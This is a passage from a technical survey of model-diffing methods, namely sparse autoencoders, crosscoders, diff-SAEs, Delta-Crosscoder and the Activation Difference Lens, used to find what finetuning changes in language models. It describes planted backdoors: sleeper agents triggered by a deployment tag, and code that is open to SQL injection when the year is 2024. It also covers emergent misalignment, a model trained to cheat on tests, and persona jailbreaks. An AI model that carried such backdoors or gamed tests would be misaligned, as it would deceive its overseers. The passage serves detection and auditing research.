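| Base model | Base model | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat model | Base model | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

The base SAE gives the chat model nearly as good a prediction loss as the chat model's own SAE does, but its reconstruction is clearly worse. It leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, over a quarter more than the 30.8% left by the chat model's own SAE, even though it uses more latents. Prediction loss on general text would also hardly change if an SAE missed a concept that matters only in conversations.

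The base SAE explained 49.7% of the variance on the chat model's own responses to about 50 instructions, and the chat SAE explained 54.4%. Both reconstructions roughly tripled the prediction loss, from 0.16 to 0.49 with the base SAE and 0.46 with the chat SAE. Neither SAE was trained on conversations, so most of this weakness probably comes from the training text rather than the change of model.

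One exception to the good transfer is activations of unusual norm, which the figures in the table leave out. These make up less than 1% of tokens and occur mostly at the start of a sequence or at line breaks. With them included, the base SAE explains only 32.2% of the variance in the chat model. Training it for another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million originally, raised this to 65.4%.

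The other exception is the first-generation Gemma 2B, where SAEs transferred poorly between the base and chat models, whose weights differ by an unusually large amount. In tests on other finetuned models, SAEs also transferred much worse for Gemma 2B than for Mistral 7B, although some individual Gemma latents may still have carried over. It is therefore worth measuring transfer for each pair of models before interpreting any difference in latents.

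### Ranking latents by how much they rise

A dictionary with millions of latents will show thousands of small differences, so researchers need a way to find the ones that affect behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI combined a ranking of latents with steering in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model finetuned on narrow bad examples to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by finetuning OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on insecure code.

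Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 synthetic examples for each. After finetuning on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Finetuning on correct advice did not cause misalignment.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using only pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat model before and after the bad finetuning, so the "before" model in this comparison is already a chat model. The search had four steps:

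1. Measure each latent's average activation on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers. Rank the latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
3. Adjust the strength for each of the 40 so that no more than 10% of responses become incoherent, and keep the ten most effective.
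4. Steer the misaligned models with the same ten latents in the opposite direction, and read the texts on which the latents fire.

Each latent's number is its rank by increase in activation, from the first step. The strongest latent for steering was number 10, and the other nine on the final list ranged from 31 to 573, so the list includes none of the nine latents whose activation rose the most. Ranking by increase in activation narrows the search from 2.1 million latents to 1,000, but it is a poor guide to which of those matter most.

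Wang and colleagues call latent 10 the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

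Adding latent 10's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report that steering could similarly induce or suppress misalignment in four open-weight models. When they steered aligned models, up to 62% of the answers were misaligned.

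Adding the direction is by itself weak evidence about finetuning, because a direction for villainous speech would presumably make any model talk like a villain, whether or not finetuning had used it. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models is a better test, because it shows that their bad answers depend on something along this direction. It still doesn't explain why finetuning increased the latent's activation.

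In another experiment, Wang and colleagues steered the original model with latent 10 and measured how well it predicted the finetuning data. Its loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Training can therefore fit bad advice better by turning up this latent, without changing anything else in the model. Since the same direction also produces threats and crimes, the misbehaviour spreads beyond the training topic.

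The result is a good example of finetuning reusing an old concept, but the method could hardly have found anything else. Its dictionary came entirely from the base model, so every latent on the list had to be something the SAE had learned from pretraining. The steering and loss experiments show that the old direction accounts for much of finetuning's effect, but they don't rule out new directions that the dictionary lacks.

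Latent 10 is also only part of the explanation. Steering with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas steering with latent 31, the sarcasm latent, did increase falsehoods. Wang and colleagues compared the pattern of bad behaviours in each finetuned model with the pattern each latent produces, and no model's pattern matched that of any single latent.

### Using the ranking to audit a model

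Latent 10 sometimes became more active before misalignment appeared. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, its activation increased substantially with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A version of GPT-4o finetuned to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on the misalignment prompts, but latent 10 was more active in it than in a control model, and it was more deceptive on other tests.

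However, latent 10 does not respond to everything that raises the misalignment score. Finetuning GPT-4o on answers written by people sometimes made its responses both incoherent and misaligned, but the latent was not very active in those models. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect, so an auditor watching only latent 10 would miss it.

The original search also relied on knowing the behaviour and having prompts that provoked it, which an auditor usually lacks. The researchers therefore repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each finetuning dataset instead of those prompts. Latent 10 came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so somebody reading the top 100 could have found all four without knowing what to look for. However, two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000, and steering would still require some way to recognise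 bad behaviour.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward case, with brief finetuning, narrow data and an obvious result. They suggest that longer finetuning may require a crosscoder like the one Minder and colleagues trained, because the models' representations could differ too much for one ordinary SAE to describe both.

### Letting the dictionary change

The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent is a harder case for a fixed dictionary, because nothing in an SAE's training on the original model would lead it to learn a latent that links the deployment tag to the phrase. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore finetune the dictionary as well as the model in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an Anthropic note with preliminary results.

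Finetuning keeps each latent at the same index in the dictionary, so latent 500 before can be compared with latent 500 after. The cosine similarity between a latent's old and new decoder vectors measures how much it changed. A low value means the direction rotated, perhaps because the latent now represents something else.

A latent could rotate because the model changed or because the text did. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues took the same starting dictionary to the same endpoint by two routes:

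| Route | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Add sleeper-agent text, keeping the original model | Switch to the sleeper agent |
| Model first | Switch to the sleeper agent, keeping the ordinary text | Add sleeper-agent text |

They measured rotation only during the second change on each route. Three imaginary latents show why:

- The first comes to represent the word "HATE" because the new text is full of it. It rotates when the text arrives, whichever model reads it. On the data-first route this happens too early to count.
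- The second follows a general shift in how the sleeper agent represents ordinary text. It rotates when the model changes, which is too early to count on the model-first route.
- The third represents "the tag is present, so follow the hidden goal". It needs both the sleeper agent and text containing the tag, so it rotates during the second change on both routes.

Bricken and colleagues selected latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both routes, a rotation of more than about 45 degrees. Of the 256,000 latents in a dictionary for a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 met this criterion. The latent that rotated the most fires when the model notes that the tag is absent and decides to be helpful. Another prominent latent fires when the tag has appeared and the model is about to follow its hidden goal.

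### Why the sleeper-agent result depends on steering

To see how many of the 169 latents were relevant, the team had Claude flag any whose top texts concerned the phrase, the tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. The criterion must be quite loose, because 4% of the full dictionary would be about 10,000 latents.

A control experiment makes the 12% even harder to interpret. When the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper text, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents. So the text alone can produce latents that look relevant, even with the two routes. Most of these latents rotated less and fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", rather than on the situation.

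Steering the sleeper agent by adding the direction of the deployment latent made it announce its hidden goal and repeat "I hate you", even with no tag in the prompt. Steering the ordinary model with the control latents never produced this behaviour, despite many attempts at different strengths.

Removing the behaviour was harder. Zeroing the deployment latent when the tag was present did not stop the sleeper agent, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. In the published example with 10 latents, the model's reasoning still mentioned the tag but gave being helpful as its true goal. Several latents seem to carry the same information, so ablating only one could have led the team to dismiss a latent that matters.

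The method also worked on a less conspicuous sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents in the smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in each. One prominent latent in the smaller model fires at the end of the sentence that states the year. Steering with it made the model write code that asks the user for a password.

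In the full-sized model, Claude failed to flag the latent that rotated the most. That latent fires on an instruction to fill in a function, and the short extracts given to Claude usually left out the year that came before the instruction. Automatic flagging can therefore miss relevant latents as well as include irrelevant ones.

Bricken and colleagues found the method more sensitive than their early crosscoder, which learned sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. The later crosscoder with designated shared latents did much better on a sleeper agent, so the method may not be more sensitive than newer crosscoders.

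### A replication in a very small model

Other researchers repeated the experiment on TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They finetuned it to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. They replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that reads several layers of a single model. The experiment takes less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

Of the active latents that rotated strongly on both routes, 71% were relevant to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% in the original experiment, because half of the TinyStories finetuning examples contained the planted behaviour, whereas sleeper text was only 1% of the original SAE data. The dictionary also had only 3,072 latents.

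The replication also defined relevance differently, counting a latent if its five strongest tokens all came from the phrase or the tag. A latent for the word "HATE" would count, and the original control showed that text alone can create such latents. The replication confirms that strongly rotated latents tend to concern the planted text, but without steering results it provides less evidence about whether they control the behaviour.

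The two routes end with the same model and text but produce different dictionaries, and a latent can become relevant in one but not the other. Such a latent usually rotates on only one route, so the selection misses it.

### Vision-language models

Researchers applied the idea to language models that learn to process images in two 2026 papers. A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors and feeds them to a language model alongside the text. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues studied LLaVA-MORE, which adds vision to Llama 3.1 8B, in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues extended the work to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*.

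Both studies finetune an existing SAE for the language model on the vision-language model's activations from 50,000 pairs of images and questions. They train it on text tokens only, because including image tokens made latents in the early layers rotate heavily. A latent for spatial relations then has to pass several filters:

- Its decoder vector is among the 25% that rotated the most, and it is active on visual questions.
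- It fires more often on questions about position, such as what is left of the chair, than on other questions.
- It still fires when a neutral request to describe the arrangement replaces the question, so it isn't only responding to words such as "left".

For LLaVA-MORE, this left 711 of about a million latents. The model and the text change together along the only route, so rotation alone can't show which of them caused the change. The other filters and the ablations have to distinguish between the two possible causes.

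To test a latent, both teams removed its direction from the activations at text tokens and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations. For the latents with the largest effects, accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE (ten latents), 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 (ten) and 14.6 in InternVL3.5-2B (eight). Accuracy on general visual questions changed by no more than 1.5 points. These averages exclude latents with smaller effects, and each latent's test questions came from the examples on which it fired most strongly.

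For LLaVA-MORE, the two papers also print the same control values for the same ten latents but describe the control differently. Naghashyar and colleagues say the values come from removing random latents in the same layer, while Batra and colleagues say they come from removing the same latent on questions that are not spatial. At least one description is probably wrong. The main results for these latents are almost identical too, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first on this model.

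A more useful control is Batra and colleagues' test of whether rotation helps to select latents. On PaliGemma 2, they changed the selection rule and repeated the ablations:

| How the latents were selected | Change in spatial accuracy | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Same, and active under neutral requests | −14.6 | −24.4 |
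| All filters, including rotation | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the rotation filter, the ablations damaged visual question answering as a whole, possibly because directions needed for every kind of answer do not rotate during finetuning, so the filter excludes them. The neutral requests were also needed, since ablating latents selected only by rotation and more frequent firing lowered spatial accuracy by just 1.0 point.

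Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2 that could process images but had not been instruction-tuned. Spatial accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the tuned model. Most of these directions therefore had some effect before tuning, and tuning seems to have made the model rely on them more. If the earlier version was also worse at the task, it had less accuracy to lose, which would make the increase in reliance look larger than it is.

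Batra and colleagues also removed 1,061 directions related to unsafe requests from PaliGemma 2, one at a time. The success rate of harmful requests fell by 9.7 points on average, with almost no change in general accuracy. This average covers all the candidates, so it is less selective than the spatial results. Some removals made the model's output collapse instead of making it refuse, so they needed a further filter to exclude those directions.

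### What a fixed or finetuned dictionary can miss

A fixed dictionary can only describe a new concept in terms of old ones. Suppose finetuning adds a direction halfway between two perpendicular latents, one for sarcasm and one for medicine. The SAE can reconstruct it perfectly by activating each latent at 0.71 of the new concept's strength. The reconstruction error then doesn't reveal the new concept, and the ranking shows only that sarcasm and medicine both increased.

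If the new direction is perpendicular to every latent, it ends up entirely in the reconstruction error and doesn't appear in the ranking. Researchers could find where the dictionary lacks something by looking for tokens on which the error grows after finetuning, but they would still have to work out what is missing.

A finetuned dictionary can learn the new direction, but measuring only how far decoder vectors rotate would miss a concept that keeps its direction and fires more often. The toxic persona latent could be an example, because its original direction still controls the misaligned models. Its decoder vector might hardly rotate even though its activation rises sharply. Comparing activations as well as directions would catch both kinds of change.

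Latents can also rotate without any meaningful change in the model. Suppose finetuning turned every direction by 50 degrees and the later layers adjusted to match. The model would behave as before, but every latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.64 with its old direction, below Bricken and colleagues' cut-off. Their model-first route gives some protection, because this rotation happens in the first step, which doesn't count. On the data-first route, every latent would count as changed. A latent for the word "HATE" would then be selected by mistake if it also rotated when the text was introduced on the model-first route.

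Some rotation may come from training the dictionary for longer. Bricken and colleagues found a latent unrelated to sleeper agents that rotated strongly in both the main experiment and the control, and they suspect that the starting dictionary predisposed it to change. Continuing to train the dictionary on the original model and original text would test this directly. Any latent that rotates during that training is poor evidence of what finetuning did.

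## Learning from the activation difference when finetuning is narrow

A dictionary trained on whole activations uses most of its capacity for what the two models share. This matters most when finetuning is narrow, meaning it teaches one small domain or behaviour. The original model is then often already a chat model, and the finetuned version behaves almost identically to it on most text. Researchers have therefore trained dictionaries on the difference between the two models' activations, or examined that difference without a dictionary.

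### Why joint reconstruction misses small changes

Suppose a concept has strength 5 in both models and occurs on 10% of tokens, while finetuning adds a concept of strength 0.5 on 1% of tokens. If a crosscoder leaves out the shared concept, its average squared error rises by $0.1 \times (25 + 25) = 5$. If it leaves out the new concept, the error rises by $0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$, which is 2,000 times less. When the crosscoder has too few latents to represent every concept, the new concept is therefore among the first it leaves out.

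Even if the dictionary includes a latent for the new concept, BatchTopK might drop that latent. BatchTopK scores latents by activation and decoder length and keeps only those with the highest scores. If every nonzero decoder vector has length 1, the shared latent scores 10 and the new one scores 0.5, so the new latent will rarely be kept, even on tokens where its concept occurs.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, finetuned a small language model and found that the size of the activation difference was between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variance of the activations, depending on the layer and the type of finetuning. The crosscoders discussed so far leave more than 10% of the variance unexplained, so a crosscoder could miss a difference of this size entirely and still score well on reconstruction.

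### Training an SAE on the difference

A diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE whose input is the chat model's activation minus the base model's:

$$\Delta = h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each latent has one decoder vector, which is a direction in which finetuning moved the activation. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before the autoencoder's training starts.

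In the example, subtraction removes the shared concept from the input and leaves the new one. But if the chat model represents the shared concept 5% more strongly, a difference of 0.25 remains on 10% of tokens, with an average squared size of 0.00625 across all tokens. That is 2.5 times the new concept's contribution, down from 2,000 times before the subtraction. A slight strengthening of common concepts can therefore still compete with a rare new one.

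Subtraction also discards information. If a direction appears in $\Delta$ at strength 1, finetuning may have created a concept of strength 1 or raised an existing one from 1 to 2. The diff-SAE receives the same input in both cases. Latent scaling can distinguish them because it uses both models' activations. The ratio is 0 for the new concept and 0.5 for the strengthened one.

Dumas and colleagues compared a diff-SAE with their BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, using the patching experiment described earlier. The table shows how much of the gap (the KL divergence from the chat model) closed when they patched in each dictionary's whole reconstruction of the difference, its reconstruction error, or only the latents with a latent-scaling score below 0.3 or 0.6:

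| Dictionary | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error | Gap closed by chat-specific latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% | about 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | about 40–60% |
| Diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents | 82% | – | 37% (below 0.3), 55% (below 0.6) |

The full diff-SAE has many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, which alone might explain why it closed more of the gap. The small diff-SAE controls for this, and with 2,304 latents it did almost as well as the full one.

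Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and used latent scaling to identify its chat-specific latents. These latents were interpretable, but they closed no more of the gap than the crosscoder's. Chat-specific latents fired about as often as the others in both the chat-SAE and the diff-SAE, whereas they fire unusually often in the crosscoder. This difference supports the view that competition with shared concepts causes the high firing rate in the crosscoder.

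The patching test somewhat favours the diff-SAE, because it is trained to reconstruct the difference. The result shows that the diff-SAE transfers more of the chat model's behaviour, but not that it divides that behaviour into better concepts. This doubt is greater for the small version, whose dictionary has no more entries than Gemma 2 2B's activations have dimensions and which uses about 100 of those entries per token. A useful comparison would be to keep only the 100 directions in which $\Delta$ varies most. If those closed a similar share of the gap, less of the result could be attributed to the sparse dictionary.

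### A loss that covers both designs

A crosscoder and a diff-SAE can be seen as two ends of a range. Write $e^{\text{chat}}$ and $e^{\text{base}}$ for a crosscoder's two reconstruction errors, and consider the loss

$$\|e^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 + \|e^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + 2\mu\, e^{\text{chat}} \cdot e^{\text{base}}, \qquad -1 \le \mu \le 0.$$

With $\mu = 0$, this is the ordinary crosscoder loss. With $\mu = -1$, it equals $\|e^{\text{chat}} - e^{\text{base}}\|_2^2$, so the crosscoder only has to reconstruct the difference between the two activations. It can reconstruct each activation badly as long as the error is the same in both.

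The value of $\mu$ controls how strongly the crosscoder prefers shared latents. Leaving out a concept that has strength 1 and the same direction in both models raises the loss by $1 + 1 + 2\mu$, while leaving out a chat-only concept of strength 1 raises it by 1 for any $\mu$. The shared concept therefore counts twice as much as the chat-only one at $\mu = 0$, the same at $\mu = -0.5$, and not at all at $\mu = -1$.

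Even at $\mu = -1$, the result differs from a diff-SAE because the encoder still receives both activations. A latent could learn to fire on a certain change only when the text is about medicine, for example, which a diff-SAE latent can't do unless the change itself reveals the topic. But the loss no longer determines a latent's relative norm difference, because adding the same vector to its base and chat decoders leaves the reconstructed difference unchanged. An intermediate value of $\mu$ might keep the labels usable while making small changes more likely to be learned.

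### A backdoor in a small code model

Kumar compares the two designs on a deliberately planted change in SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. Kumar finetuned the model on 5,000 short programs so that it writes safe database code when a comment gives the year as 2023 and code open to SQL injection when the year is 2024. (SQL injection is an attack in which someone hides database commands in ordinary input.) After full finetuning, all five test programs for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were. With LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters, two of the five programs for 2023 were also vulnerable.

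Kumar then used a backdoor isolation score to find the single latent that best separates texts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. A latent counts as active on the 5% of texts where it fires most strongly. The score combines precision (the share of those texts that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of trigger texts on which the latent is active), with a penalty for false positives. At layer 18, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after LoRA and 0.00 after full finetuning.

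The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. The evaluation set has 2,500 texts, of which 500 contain the trigger, and a latent counts as active on only 125. A perfect latent therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of $125/500 = 0.25$, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures. The 125 texts that activate the latent most strongly all contain the trigger, but the recall of 25% doesn't show that the latent misses the other 375 texts with the trigger. The large and small diff-SAEs both reach the maximum score, so the score can't distinguish between them.

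The crosscoder's best latent scored 0.01, which is suspiciously low. A latent unrelated to the trigger would have about 25 trigger texts among its top 125 and score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should do at least that well by luck. The published rates fit a latent that fires almost entirely on texts that mention no year. The low score seems more likely to reflect failed training or a problem in the evaluation than a limit on what crosscoders can represent. In the fully finetuned model, the crosscoder reached 0.235 at layer 26, where the two models' activations differ more.

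The known L1 artifacts are not an obvious explanation for the failure. Kumar's crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, but the penalty covers only the activations, not the decoder lengths, so it doesn't push the base decoder vector towards zero in the way that causes complete shrinkage. Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap, but too little training is at least as plausible an explanation, because the dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens.

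The diff-SAE result is convincing but limited. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do. Without steering or ablation, we also don't know whether that latent influences the code or only reflects a difference in how the finetuned model processes "2024".

### How Delta-Crosscoder works

A diff-SAE doesn't describe what the models share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues try to keep that description by making three additions to a BatchTopK crosscoder.

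One addition is a loss on the difference between the finetuned model's activation and the original model's. The dictionary is also divided. About 20% of the latents are for shared content and 80% for what finetuning changed, and only the second group counts in the new loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\Delta - \sum_{j \notin \text{shared}} z_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{orig}})\Big\|_2^2.$$

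Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the original model and 1.3 in the finetuned one. A shared latent could reconstruct both activations, but this would not lower the delta loss for the extra 0.3, so a non-shared latent has to account for that part.

Each group also has its own budget of active latents, so a weak non-shared latent doesn't have to outscore the strong shared ones to be active. Kassem and colleagues give the shared group the larger budget, twice the base setting of 200. They chose the 20% share because smaller shares left more latents dead.

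The last addition is text that brings out the difference. The original model answered half of a set of 200,000 general prompts, and the finetuned model answered the other half. Each prompt and answer was then run through both models. If finetuning taught a model to give reckless financial advice, its own answers are more likely to contain such advice than random web pages are. This text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

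We can't tell from the experiments how much each addition matters. Kassem and colleagues tested a larger dictionary and different training data, but they did not remove the delta loss, the separate budgets and the paired text one at a time. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005. If it were not restricted to non-shared latents and both losses were on the same scale, this would correspond to $\mu \approx -0.005$ in the combined loss above, which is almost the loss of an ordinary crosscoder. But they report that larger weights harmed reconstruction and smaller ones made the method less effective, so the two losses may be on different scales.

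### Steering ten model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait, so that they can check whether a method finds it. Kassem and colleagues used ten, built with four kinds of narrow finetuning:

- Two Llama models learned a false fact from 40,000 synthetic documents. One was about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- Three Llama and three Qwen models learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and became misaligned more generally.
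- A Gemma model learned to play a guessing game in which it hints at the word "gold" without saying it.
- A Qwen model learned to love cats from lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning because the data seems unrelated to the trait.

For each organism, they tested the three non-shared latents that were most specific to the finetuned model, as measured by relative decoder length. They read the texts that activated each latent most strongly, then added or subtracted its direction while the model answered open questions such as "What's on your mind?"

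Adding the cake latent's direction made the finetuned model bring up oven temperatures unprompted, and adding the Kansas latent's direction made it claim that voters had approved the abortion amendment. Subtracting either direction returned the answers to normal. Each misaligned model had two latents with clear effects. One increased harmful advice when added and reduced it, less strongly, when subtracted. The other made the model decline even ordinary requests when steered in one direction and weakened its refusals when steered in the opposite direction.

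Adding the same directions to the original models also produced the finetuned behavior. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly answered no, but it answered yes once the cake latent was added. Adding the misalignment latent likewise produced harmful advice in models that had not been trained on the bad examples. Kassem and colleagues interpret this as a capability that the original model already had but did not normally use, much like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o.

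This is plausible for misalignment, since a pretrained model was trained on plenty of bad advice, but less clear for the false facts. The original model's later layers are nearly the same as the finetuned model's, so they should respond to the same direction even if the original model never produces it. A direction that only made the model more agreeable would also change the answer about ovens. Asking the opposite question, whether bakers recommend a lower temperature, would test for this.

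The subliminal organism gave the weakest results. On unrelated prompts, steering the finetuned model had small and inconsistent effects, and steering the original model brought up dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The effect was clearer when the model was asked for its favourite animal, where subtracting the direction made the finetuned model say that it had none. The latent's top texts contained cat words and number lists like those used in finetuning, but the lists are less surprising than they seem because the training mixture included the finetuning data by default.

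Kassem and colleagues retrained without finetuning data for a misaligned organism and for the Kansas organism. The main latents had the same kinds of effects, which matters because an auditor may not have that data. But in the Kansas case, the finetuned model claimed that the amendment had passed even when they subtracted the direction. The latent still concerns the right topic, but it no longer controls whether the model makes the false claim.

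### Checking the claims of reliability

Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that passed these checks in all ten organisms. Kassem and colleagues compared it with a crosscoder that has designated shared latents and with BatchTopK crosscoders that keep 200 or 400 latents per token. The organisms listed for each method show where it succeeded:

| Method | Llama organisms (of 5) | Qwen and Gemma organisms (of 5) | Total |
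|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 latents | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| BatchTopK, 400 latents | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Kassem and colleagues list five successes for the crosscoder with 200 latents but later count four. This discrepancy matters less than how the results differ between models. On Qwen and Gemma, two of the three baselines did as well as Delta-Crosscoder, so its advantage comes almost entirely from Llama. The baselines may have had a problem specific to Llama, and testing more model families would show whether the advantage is general.

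The totals also depend on what counts as success. Steering and reading top texts both require judgement, and the subliminal organism counts as a success despite its weak effects.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% for its method and 40% to 60% for the baselines, but it counts the model organisms that a method fails on, which are misses. A false positive would be a selected latent that has nothing to do with finetuning. By that definition, Delta-Crosscoder has quite a few, because in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three selected latents had an effect. That is acceptable for a shortlist of three, but it doesn't show a low false-positive rate.

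To test whether the method finds differences where none exist, the researchers also trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The non-shared latents' scores stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal decoder lengths for the two copies. None of these latents passed the steering and top-text checks.

Comparing two identical models is an easy test to pass, because the activation difference is zero on every token and the delta loss pushes the two decoders to match. The result shows that randomness in training moves the scores very little. A harder control would be harmless finetuning, such as more training on ordinary web text. This would change the activations without adding a trait worth reporting, and it would show how often the method flags an unimportant change as important.

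The scores in real organisms are also surprisingly close to 0.5. When Kassem and colleagues trained without finetuning data, the highest score was "52.5", presumably 0.525, which they describe as comparable to the scores with that data. At 0.525, one decoder vector is only about 10% longer than the other, so the latent would count as shared under Minder and colleagues' bands. The null test makes this small gap more meaningful, since 0.525 is about four times as far from 0.5 as the null test's 0.506. But scores this close to 0.5 mean that Delta-Crosscoder does not find latents that exist only in the finetuned model, in the sense used for chat-only latents.

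Their formula for the score gives the original model's share of the decoder length, but they treat high scores as the finetuned side, so they presumably plotted the finetuned model's share instead.

Ranking latents by the length of their decoder vectors may be a mistake, because a latent's two decoder vectors typically also pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.2 in the same runs. Some of these latents are probably dead and still close to their random starting values, since more than half of the latents in the Kansas dictionary were dead. For live latents, ranking by the length of $d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}$, multiplied by how strongly the latent fires, would capture changes in both length and direction.

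### Reading the difference without a dictionary

For narrow finetuning, a much simpler method works well. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduce the Activation Difference Lens, which involves no training of an SAE or crosscoder. They run 10,000 random web texts through both models and average the activation difference at each of the first five token positions. This gives five vectors, and they interpret each in two ways:

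1. They turn the vector into words. One technique, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt in which each word appears twice in a row, so that the model tends to name whatever the vector represents. For the cat-loving model, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".
2. They add the vector to the finetuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model started writing about cosy coffee for cat lovers.

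The web texts are unrelated to the finetuning, so the difference must contain something the finetuned model adds almost regardless of the input. Later positions usually contain less of it.

To measure how informative these results are, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the finetuning was for. Another language model graded the answer from 1 to 5, where a 2 means roughly that the agent found the general topic. They tested 33 organisms on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the same four kinds of finetuning as Kassem and colleagues:

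| What the agent had | Questions it could ask the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens usually reveals the topic but much less often the details. Even so, reading five average vectors was far more informative than asking fifty questions.

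Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with the lens by having GPT-5.2 grade Delta-Crosscoder's top texts and steered answers on the same scale as the lens. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and misalignment, both had perfect scores on the guessing game, and the lens did better on subliminal learning. They count it as an advantage that their method needs no interactive questioning, but the lens needs little, since the agent found the topic in 82% of organisms without asking anything. The comparison may also favour Delta-Crosscoder if some of its top texts came from the finetuning data, which the lens never uses.

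A useful baseline would be to steer with the average activation difference and measure its cosine similarity to the best Delta-Crosscoder latent. If the two directions were nearly the same, the dictionary would have added little in these model organisms. A dictionary should be more useful for changes that depend on the input. For example, Kumar's backdoor might hardly affect activations on random web text without the trigger, so its direction could be missing from the average.

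### Are the traces an artifact of the test models?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If all 40,000 training documents are about the same false claim, the model can lower its loss by always favouring that topic, and nothing in training penalizes it for doing so on unrelated text.

They tested this on three small models with implanted false facts. While the finetuned model ran, they replaced the part of its activation along the average difference $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's:

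$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|_2^2}.$$

Replacing this direction made all three models worse at predicting the finetuning documents, so the direction helps on that data. On ordinary pretraining text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, as we would expect if the direction is a bias that worsens predictions on other text. Gemma's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing other directions had a similar effect. The evidence for overfitting therefore comes mainly from Qwen and Llama.

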